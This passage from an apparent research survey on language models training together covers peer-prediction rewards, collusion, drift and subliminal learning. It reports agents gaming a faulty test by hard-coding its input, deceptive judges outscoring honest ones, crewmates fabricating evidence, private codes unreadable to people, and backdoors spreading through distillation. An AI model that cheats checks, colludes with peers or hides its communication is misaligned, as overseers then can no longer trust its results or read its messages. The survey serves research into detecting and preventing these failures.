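True answers don't rule out every exploit. *V1* (2026) trains a model to write solutions and to judge them, and rewards the judging for matching the results of tests. It describes two ways for this to collapse:

- The judge gives every solution a safe middle score, such as 0.5. A threshold in the judge's reward prevents this.
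- The generator writes empty solutions. The judge easily recognises them as wrong and earns a high reward, although nothing useful has happened. This can occur if the judge trains on pairs in which both solutions are wrong.

The judge's verdicts in the second case are perfectly accurate, which shows that models trained together can earn rewards for nothing even without errors in judging, if one model's reward depends on how easy the other makes its job.

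In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026), joint training temporarily improved results on the benchmark that supplied the training problems, but the gains didn't carry over to a second benchmark. A rising pass rate during training wasn't enough to show that the model had improved.

### Peer prediction

Economists faced this problem before language model researchers did. People who run a restaurant review website, or a course in which students grade one another, often can't check the reports they receive. Peer prediction, which Peer-Predictive Self-Training borrows, began as a way to pay people for honest reports in such cases.

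Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first such scheme in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). It uses one person's report to predict another's, and pays the first person according to how good the prediction was. Honesty pays strictly more than any alternative, provided that everyone else is honest too (*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, 2020). But the operator has to know beforehand how people's reports are related (*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, 2025). As in the matching game, people in early schemes could also earn more by all giving the same report.

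Later schemes fix this by using several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, build on a 2013 scheme by Dasgupta and Ghosh. Two judges earn 1 if they agree on a task they share. They lose 1 if one judge's report on a second task matches the other's report on a third. The average score is therefore

score = chance of agreeing on the same task − chance of agreeing on different tasks

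In an example from Shnayder and colleagues, two judges both see 40% of tasks as good and 30% as bad, and they differ on the other 30%. Each judge sees 55% of tasks as good overall. If both report honestly, their reports match 70% of the time when they judge the same task and 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of the time when they judge different tasks.

| What the judges do | Same task | Different tasks | Score |
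|---|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both always say "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One is honest, one always says "good" | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Both say the opposite of what they see | 0.70 | 0.505 | 0.195 |
| Both say "good" if the answer is long (half are) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Praise for everything now earns nothing, because judges that always say "good" agree just as often on unrelated tasks.

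Grades from 1 to 5 need a further change, because a judge that gives a 4 can reasonably expect its peer to give a 5. Shnayder and colleagues therefore count two grades as agreeing if they occur together more often than they would by chance. Honest judging then earns a reward at least as high as any other strategy, and strictly higher than any strategy that ignores the answer.

#### Assumptions that trained models may break

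The guarantee fails in the last row of the table. The theory assumes that each judge has only one piece of information about a task, its honest opinion. A language model also has access to length, formatting and tone, and two models can agree perfectly on these. In the example, judging by length earns more than twice as much reward as judging honestly.

*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that when judges share a second cue, no scheme based only on their reports can guarantee that honesty earns the highest reward, unless its designer knows how the reports are distributed. Without that knowledge, the reports don't show which cue the judges are reporting.

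The theory also treats tasks as interchangeable. If half of a batch is easy arithmetic and half is hard proofs, two models could approve all the arithmetic, reject all the proofs and receive a reward of 0.50 without reading anything closely. Shared errors would also increase the reward, because models that misjudge the same answers agree more often on the same task than on different ones.

Finally, most of the proofs assume that a judge follows one fixed strategy, whereas a model in training keeps changing. In *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, Feng, Yu and Chen (2022) studied two learners that can report honestly, report the opposite, always say yes or always say no. They used the scheme in the table, with the previous task serving as the different task. The total earned by always saying yes can then never exceed 1, because each subtraction cancels the payment from the round before.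 The total earned by reporting honestly has no such limit, and as it grows, both learners report honestly more often.

Feng, Yu and Chen prove that two learners from a family that chooses by total past reward end up either both honest or both reversing every report. The rewards are the same in either case, so telling them apart takes a little outside information, such as knowing that most answers are good.

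The proof requires each learner to receive feedback on what all four strategies would have earned, but a language model learns only from the responses it writes. It also has far more than four strategies, including judging by length. Feng, Yu and Chen also show that, for any scheme of this type, some learners still collude even though they have no regret, meaning that on average no single strategy would have earned them noticeably more.

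#### Peer prediction with language models

Reviews and solutions rarely match word for word, but a language model can estimate how much one text helps to predict another. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (2024) uses this estimate to score written reviews. One version also gives the model a synopsis that everyone knows, so that a review earns credit only for what it adds. That could stop some superficial cues from earning credit, if the designer can list them. The theory behind the method makes the strong assumption that the language model's probabilities are accurate.

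*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied the idea to training. Several models answer a question, and another model, called the expert, predicts one answer with and without a second answer in its context. As in Peer-Predictive Self-Training, the second answer's score is how much it raises the log-probability the expert assigns to the first.

Qiu and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B less truthful by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used for scoring had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a judge model with 7 billion parameters restored less.

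A small expert may work well because it can't answer the question itself. It has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer hurts its prediction more. With a larger expert, the method can score wrong answers higher than correct ones. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5B expert and −0.16 with a 7B expert. For grades from an ordinary 7B judge, the correlation with correctness was 0.24.

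The method's average scores had a correlation with accuracy of 0.80 across topics in mathematics, but only 0.02 across topics in the humanities, where a substitute for answer keys would be most useful.

Qiu and colleagues tested collusion directly by telling one, two or three of four models to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a lone deceiver scored below the honest models, but deceivers outscored them once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest models mostly still scored higher, although the results were mixed with three deceivers.

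The expert's weights never changed in these experiments, and the answers came from before training, so they aren't examples of peer training. Peer-Predictive Self-Training trains its models together, but its score only sets the size of each update. Neither study tests whether a cohort given peer-prediction rewards throughout a run finds a shortcut such as length.

### Cheating that spreads among agents

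Models that read one another's work can also pick up a way to earn rewards for nothing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents' weights did not change, so the results show what models do after reading a peer's work, not what they learn from training on it.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one visible test whose expected answer was wrong. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to pass the test anyway, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the wrong answer.

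When gpt-5.6-luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the team's record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Results varied for other models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

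Rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. When an AI reviewer read the code, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats both because acceptance implies permission and because the code shows a method that passes when every correct solution fails. Rejection removes the permission, but agents can still see the method in the record.

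The effect carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Starting that problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared without the conversation itself.

Training could make a model keep a cheat it picked up from a peer, though Vaid leaves this open. In CoMAS, models read earlier rounds of discussion before writing solutions, then train on what they wrote. Success-Gated Transfer would be a more direct route, because it passes a peer's correct solution to a model that failed. If a faulty test accepted a cheat, the failed model would train on it as a correct solution.

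### Hidden authors, rotating judges and true answers

Hiding the author's name can prevent favours between particular models, as long as the writing style doesn't reveal the author. But models can still praise everything or prefer long answers without knowing who wrote what. Names also made little difference in one of Vaid's experiments, where agents copied a working cheat about as often when it had no author as when it came from an accepted teammate.

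Rotating the judges makes it harder for two models to develop a private convention and reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. It doesn't correct habits that all the judges share, such as those the four copies of one model started with in CoMAS's main experiment. Zhou attributes the inflated approval to what the judge reads before deciding, not to the number of judges. A reward designed to stop the judge from anchoring on the answer it is shown prevented the inflation in all three runs.

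Checking judgments against true answers addresses the cause, because it gives the judge a reason to be accurate. Gao and colleagues compare two methods in which a trusted evaluator checks a random share of the judgments and rewards the judge for accuracy. For the remaining judgments, one method bases the reward on a peer-prediction score and the other gives a fixed reward.

Suppose a checked judgment gives an honest judge an average reward of 0.3 and gives nothing to a judge that goes by length. Suppose also that careful judging lowers the reward by 0.03, perhaps because of a penalty on long reasoning. If unchecked judgments get a fixed reward, honest judging gets more reward once the share of checked judgments exceeds 0.03/0.3, or 10%. With peer prediction, unchecked judgments get 0.195 for honesty and 0.50 for going by length, as in the earlier table. Honest judging then gets more reward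 only if the evaluator checks more than 55% of the judgments. Peer prediction makes the problem worse here because it rewards the judges for keeping their convention.

Gao and colleagues prove that this ordering holds for a wide range of peer-prediction schemes, under assumptions about the shared cue. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) gives a way to measure how well a scheme works in other settings. A score of 1 means the scheme works as well as checking every task, and 0 means it works no better than paying at random.

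The training equivalent of fixed pay is to update the judge only on answers that someone has checked. The judge must not be able to tell which answers those are, or it could be accurate on them and lenient on the rest. The checks must also be correct. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, because an error in a visible test was what originally made cheating rewarding.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that rewards a model generates entirely by itself often fail to produce a reliable judge, and that human preference data is still necessary. Checking a small sample of answers can at least warn the developer by showing how often the judges approve wrong ones.

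## How language, standards and behaviour drift

Drift is a gradual change in a cohort's language, standards or behaviour, away from where outside evidence would keep it. A cohort can drift a long way without getting any more answers wrong. Suppose two models that solve problems together gradually start writing "roughly" in front of exact values. Both read the word the same way, so their answers stay correct, their rewards stay high and they agree as often as before, but an outsider would misunderstand them.

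### Two models chasing each other

Drift happens because each model's target is another model that is also moving. Let a and b be two models' positions on some scale, such as how strictly each one grades. At every step, each model moves a tenth of the way towards the other and also gets a small random push, u or v, from whatever was in the batch:

new a = a + 0.1 × (b − a) + u

new b = b + 0.1 × (a − b) + v

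Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap between the models, and averaging the two lines gives their average position:

new gap = 0.8 × gap + (u − v)

new average = average + (u + v) / 2

The gap between the models shrinks by a fifth at every step, so they stay close together. But their moves towards each other cancel in the average, so nothing pulls the average back, and it drifts as the random pushes add up. A developer who tracks only how well the models agree will miss this drift.

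Now suppose that at each step, each model also moves 1% of the way towards a fixed point at 0. This shrinks the average by 1% before the pushes are added. The table gives typical distances (standard deviations) when both models start at 0 and a typical push has size 1.

| Steps | Gap between the models | Average's distance from 0, no anchor | Average's distance from 0, 1% pull |
|---|---|---|---|
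| 100 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 22 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.4 | 71 | 5.0 |

The anchor limits how far a steady push can move the models. If both models are pushed by 0.01 in the same direction at every step, their average moves by 10 over 1,000 steps without the anchor. With it, the average never gets past 1, where the anchor's pull cancels the push. This limit is good if the push came from a bias but bad if it came from something worth learning.

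A frozen member has a similar effect. If each learner moves a tenth of the way towards the average of all the other members at each step, the learners' average moves 5% of the remaining distance towards a single frozen member per step in a cohort of three, but only 1% in a cohort of 11.

Real training is far more complicated, but the judges in CoMAS may have drifted like this when they became stricter without being rewarded for it.

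### When agents stopped using ordinary English

Language can drift in its grammar, as when "Is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?"; in the meanings of its words, as when "an old teaching" comes to mean "an old man"; or in how words relate to actions, as when an agent agrees to one trade and then makes another. These examples come from *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), which builds on a taxonomy from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020).

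#### Negotiation

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained small recurrent networks as agents that negotiated in English to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent received only its own values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, and one then practised against another with reinforcement learning. When both agents learned, their messages moved away from human language. The researchers therefore froze one agent and trained the other with one update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates.

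With these precautions, the learner's language changed little. Its perplexity on human messages (roughly, how many equally likely words it was choosing between) rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Its average score against the frozen agent rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10, but its score against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3, because fewer negotiations ended in a deal. The frozen agent compromised too readily, which may have taught the learner to push too hard.

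#### Translation

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) measured drift more directly. One agent translated French image captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first agent's reward depended only on the probability the second assigned to the correct German translation. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

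| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both learn | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both learn, with a reward for fluent English | 23.6 | 27.7 |
| Both learn, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 24.8 | 28.1 |

When both agents learned, the German improved but the English score fell by more than half. Training only the second agent achieved about three-quarters of the improvement in German with no drift.

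The two extra rewards came from frozen models and improved both languages. A fluency reward alone doesn't preserve meaning. Lee and colleagues point out that a sentence about democracy would pass as good English even if the message was meant to be about two elephants and a lion. The second reward, from a model that matches captions to pictures, penalises such substitutions.

#### Seeded iterated learning

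Lu and colleagues used the same translation game to test a remedy that needs no extra data. They copied both agents and trained the copies together for a limited number of steps. The copy of the first agent then translated French sentences into English, and the original first agent trained briefly on these translations. The original second agent adapted to the result, and the cycle repeated.

The short period of imitation is meant to pass on the copy's regular habits but not its odd ones. In most cycles, a separate language model scored the original agent's English as more natural than the copy's after the original had imitated it. Ordinary joint training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2, while seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 and kept the English score at its starting level.

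The pressure to drift remained, though. When Lu and colleagues switched back to ordinary joint training after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps, the English score immediately began to fall sharply while the German score kept rising.

Training on many tasks can also limit drift in meaning. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) proved that it eliminates this drift in a family of simple signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game.

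### Private conventions in newer models

These early agents were tiny by current standards, but a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters had similar problems in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The models played Among Us, a game in which four crewmates try to identify an imposter who is killing them. A crewmate earned a reward for winning and another when its message made the other crewmates more confident about who the imposter really was.

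When the KL penalty was too weak, the models began to write random tokens within a few iterations and stopped improving. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes stopped talking. Only the imposter still spoke, so the crewmates won nearly every game by voting out whoever had spoken. This convention would fail against an imposter who knew about it. Freezing one crewmate solved the problem because that crewmate didn't follow the convention.

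The final crewmates still spoke understandable English and won twice as often as crewmates trained without the extra signals for listening and speaking. But their standard of honesty slipped, and they sometimes made up evidence to get the right player voted out. The reward depended on whether the others came to believe the truth, and a convincing lie could achieve that as well as an honest report.

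Models can also form private conventions without any training. In *GlossoGen* (2026), agents running on GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 had to solve a task together using messages of at most 150 characters. They developed systematic codes that most people would struggle to read. Open-weight models stayed close to English. If a cohort trained on such messages, the code could become part of the weights, though *GlossoGen* doesn't test this.

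#### Unreadable reasoning

Co-RL rewards only the final answer, so the reasoning before it can drift. The evidence on how that reasoning changes comes from models trained alone. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, found that DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and stray foreign characters into their reasoning before giving a clear answer. Accuracy fell sharply when a model had only the readable parts of its reasoning to work from, but across repeated attempts at the same question, Jose found no real link between unreadable reasoning and success.

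Some of the effect may come from how the hosting provider runs the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 test through a different provider and found an average illegibility score of 2.30 instead of 4.30.

In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised training on school mathematics, using three small models and five runs of each method per model. Other models then tried to guess the final answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the problem. Llama's and Gemma's reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning, but Qwen's was not, probably because Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after answering.

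The Llama and Gemma runs were also worse at reading one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. All the runs of a model started from the same weights, so each had drifted in its own direction. Models in a cohort that share only final answers might therefore become harder for one another to read, while models rewarded for using one another's text might develop a common dialect. Both are guesses, because Sullivan and Koller trained every model alone.

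### Subliminal learning

Behaviour can also drift through text that has nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A prompt tells a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any output that contains anything else.
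3. A second copy of the same base model, the student, trains on the lists without seeing the prompt.
4. The researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, training students on 25,800 lists. A student that learned through the smallest possible adapter named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that updated all its weights.

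#### Why numbers can carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. Suppose a model has two weights. Its preference for cats depends on the first weight, and its choice of numbers depends on the sum of the two. The teacher's first weight is 2 higher than the student's, so its sum is also 2 higher. Training the student to match the teacher's numbers raises the student's sum by 2, and gradient descent splits the change equally, adding 1 to each weight. The student's preference for cats therefore rises half as much as the teacher's did, although the student trained only on numbers.

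More generally, let d be the difference between the teacher's weights and the student's, and let x be the direction in which the weights affect the numbers. For small differences, the student's update is proportional to (d · x)x. Its overlap with d is

(d · x)x · d = (d · x)²

which is never negative. So matching the teacher's output on any data either moves the student towards the teacher or has no effect on how close they are. In a different base model, the weights that control numbers may have nothing to do with cats, and the argument no longer holds.

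#### Later replications

Nief and colleagues used one learning rate throughout and found that the effect was weak in very small and very large adapters and vanished when all the weights could change. They concluded that it was an artifact of adapters. Feng, Springer and colleagues tuned the rate for each adapter size and found that the preference transferred most strongly with the smallest adapters. With 500,000 lists, the preference also transferred strongly when all the weights could change.

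In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. They used versions of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher.

| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (points) |
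|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

A common starting point wasn't necessary, but it made the effect much stronger when students learned from the teacher's numbers. Other students wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's token probabilities for it, much as in Gu and colleagues' two-way method. A liking for bears then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage.

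*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skills and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) can spread in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. For example, when a model trained to count letters answered everyday instructions, training a copy of the original model on those answers made the copy better at counting letters.

#### What this could mean for a cohort

Many cohorts are copies of one base model, including those in CoMAS's main experiment, OPCoD, and Gu and colleagues' method. No published experiment seems to test subliminal learning among models that teach each other. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) says it is still worth investigating whether traits survive even repeated one-way distillation. The implications below are therefore inferences.

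The risk should be greatest when models train on a peer's text or token probabilities, as in codistillation and Success-Gated Transfer. Filters like OPCoD's, which discards comments unrelated to the problem, wouldn't help, because a relevant comment can still carry the trait. Votes in Co-RL carry much less information, since each model passes on only one short answer per problem. Transfer through text should be weaker between models from different families, but Tang and colleagues' results suggest that using different families offers less protection when models train to match a peer's token probabilities.

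A model may pick up a trait from preferences between answers alone. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe a method that filters an existing set of answer pairs, none written by a biased model, and keeps those where a prompt about loving owls most increases a model's preference for the chosen answer. A student trained on those pairs also develops a preference for owls. Panel-of-Peers also trains on pairs that its members select, so a judge's hidden preference might spread through it.

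If two copies teach each other and only one has the trait, the simple update from earlier suggests that both would end up with the same weaker version of it. Their average would not return to its earlier level.

### How well the anchors hold

#### The KL penalty

If a policy maximises its reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, the best possible policy is

probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

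If right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the penalty weight β is 0.5, training can raise the odds of a right answer by a factor of at most e² ≈ 7.4. A model that starts at 50% can reach 88%, but one that starts at 1% can reach only 7%. This fits the theoretical result in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) that the penalty preserves variety but lowers training accuracy and can limit how much a weak model improves.

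This drawback doesn't always appear in practice. In *RSPO* (2025), which trains a model against itself, adding a KL penalty increased both the variety of responses and the win rate. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), a KL penalty keeps the challenger from writing hard but meaningless problems.

Sullivan and Koller prove that any limit on drift also limits the reward a model can reach. But their measure counts any departure from the distribution of human text, including becoming more certain of right answers. A model could write its reasoning exactly as people do, always end with the right answer, and still count as having drifted without limit. So the theorem doesn't show that keeping the reasoning readable must lower accuracy.

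A KL penalty may even help hidden traits spread. In Feng, Springer and colleagues' experiments with answer pairs, raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 made students pick up the preference for owls more strongly, while at 0.02 they barely picked it up. This is possibly because a general liking for owls is a simpler way to fit the data than memorising each pair, and a penalty favours simple changes. The experiments didn't involve models that teach each other, but a developer shouldn't assume that a penalty meant to prevent strange language will also stop hidden preferences from spreading.

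#### Continued training on human text

Lu and colleagues added a loss on human text to the loss from the translation game and tested different weights for it. With a weight of 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English collapsed. A weight of 1 stopped the drift and reduced the German gain by only about 0.1 points. With a weight of 5, the gain fell to about 9 points.

Training on human text protects against drift only in the language that the text contains. Lu and colleagues suspect that a small collection of human text can also cause overfitting, because in a simpler game the agents' language became unstable late in training.

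#### Frozen members

Freezing one model worked in both the negotiation and Among Us experiments. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) also uses a fixed listener to keep a learning speaker's words close to their original meanings. But a frozen model can't improve. In Lu and colleagues' translation game, freezing the first agent limited the gain in German to 5.3 points, less than half the gain from joint training.

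The frozen member also has to be in a role where drift would reduce reward. In Among Us, a frozen crewmate broke the convention of silence by talking. It didn't stop the others from making up evidence, probably because a lie could persuade it too.

#### Outside tests

Pairing a cohort's members with strangers is a simple way to reveal a private convention. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents that had trained together in a cooking game scored 18.5 with their own team but only 3.0 with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a different learning rule scored 2.8 with their own team and 10.0 with strangers. Choosing by team score alone would have meant picking the agents that were worse with strangers. These agents were not language models, but the same test would suit a cohort that works through conversation.

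*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) tests whether agents use individual words consistently. The agents describe the same events, and a program approves only the terms they apply consistently, with repeat tests to catch later changes. Restricting fine-tuned language models to approved terms cut their disagreements by 51%. The tests could catch drift shared by all the agents only if at least one agent came from outside the cohort.

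Hidden traits are harder to test for. In experiments by Feng, Springer and colleagues, many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, yet mentioned the teacher's favourite in answers to everyday questions. The wording of the system prompt also matters. One student model trained by Nief and colleagues named the wolf 50% of the time with the system prompt from its training, but 13% without it. A test therefore needs both direct and everyday questions, asked with the system prompt used in the cohort's training. The results must also be kept out of the reward, or the models could learn to pass the test while continuing to drift elsewhere.
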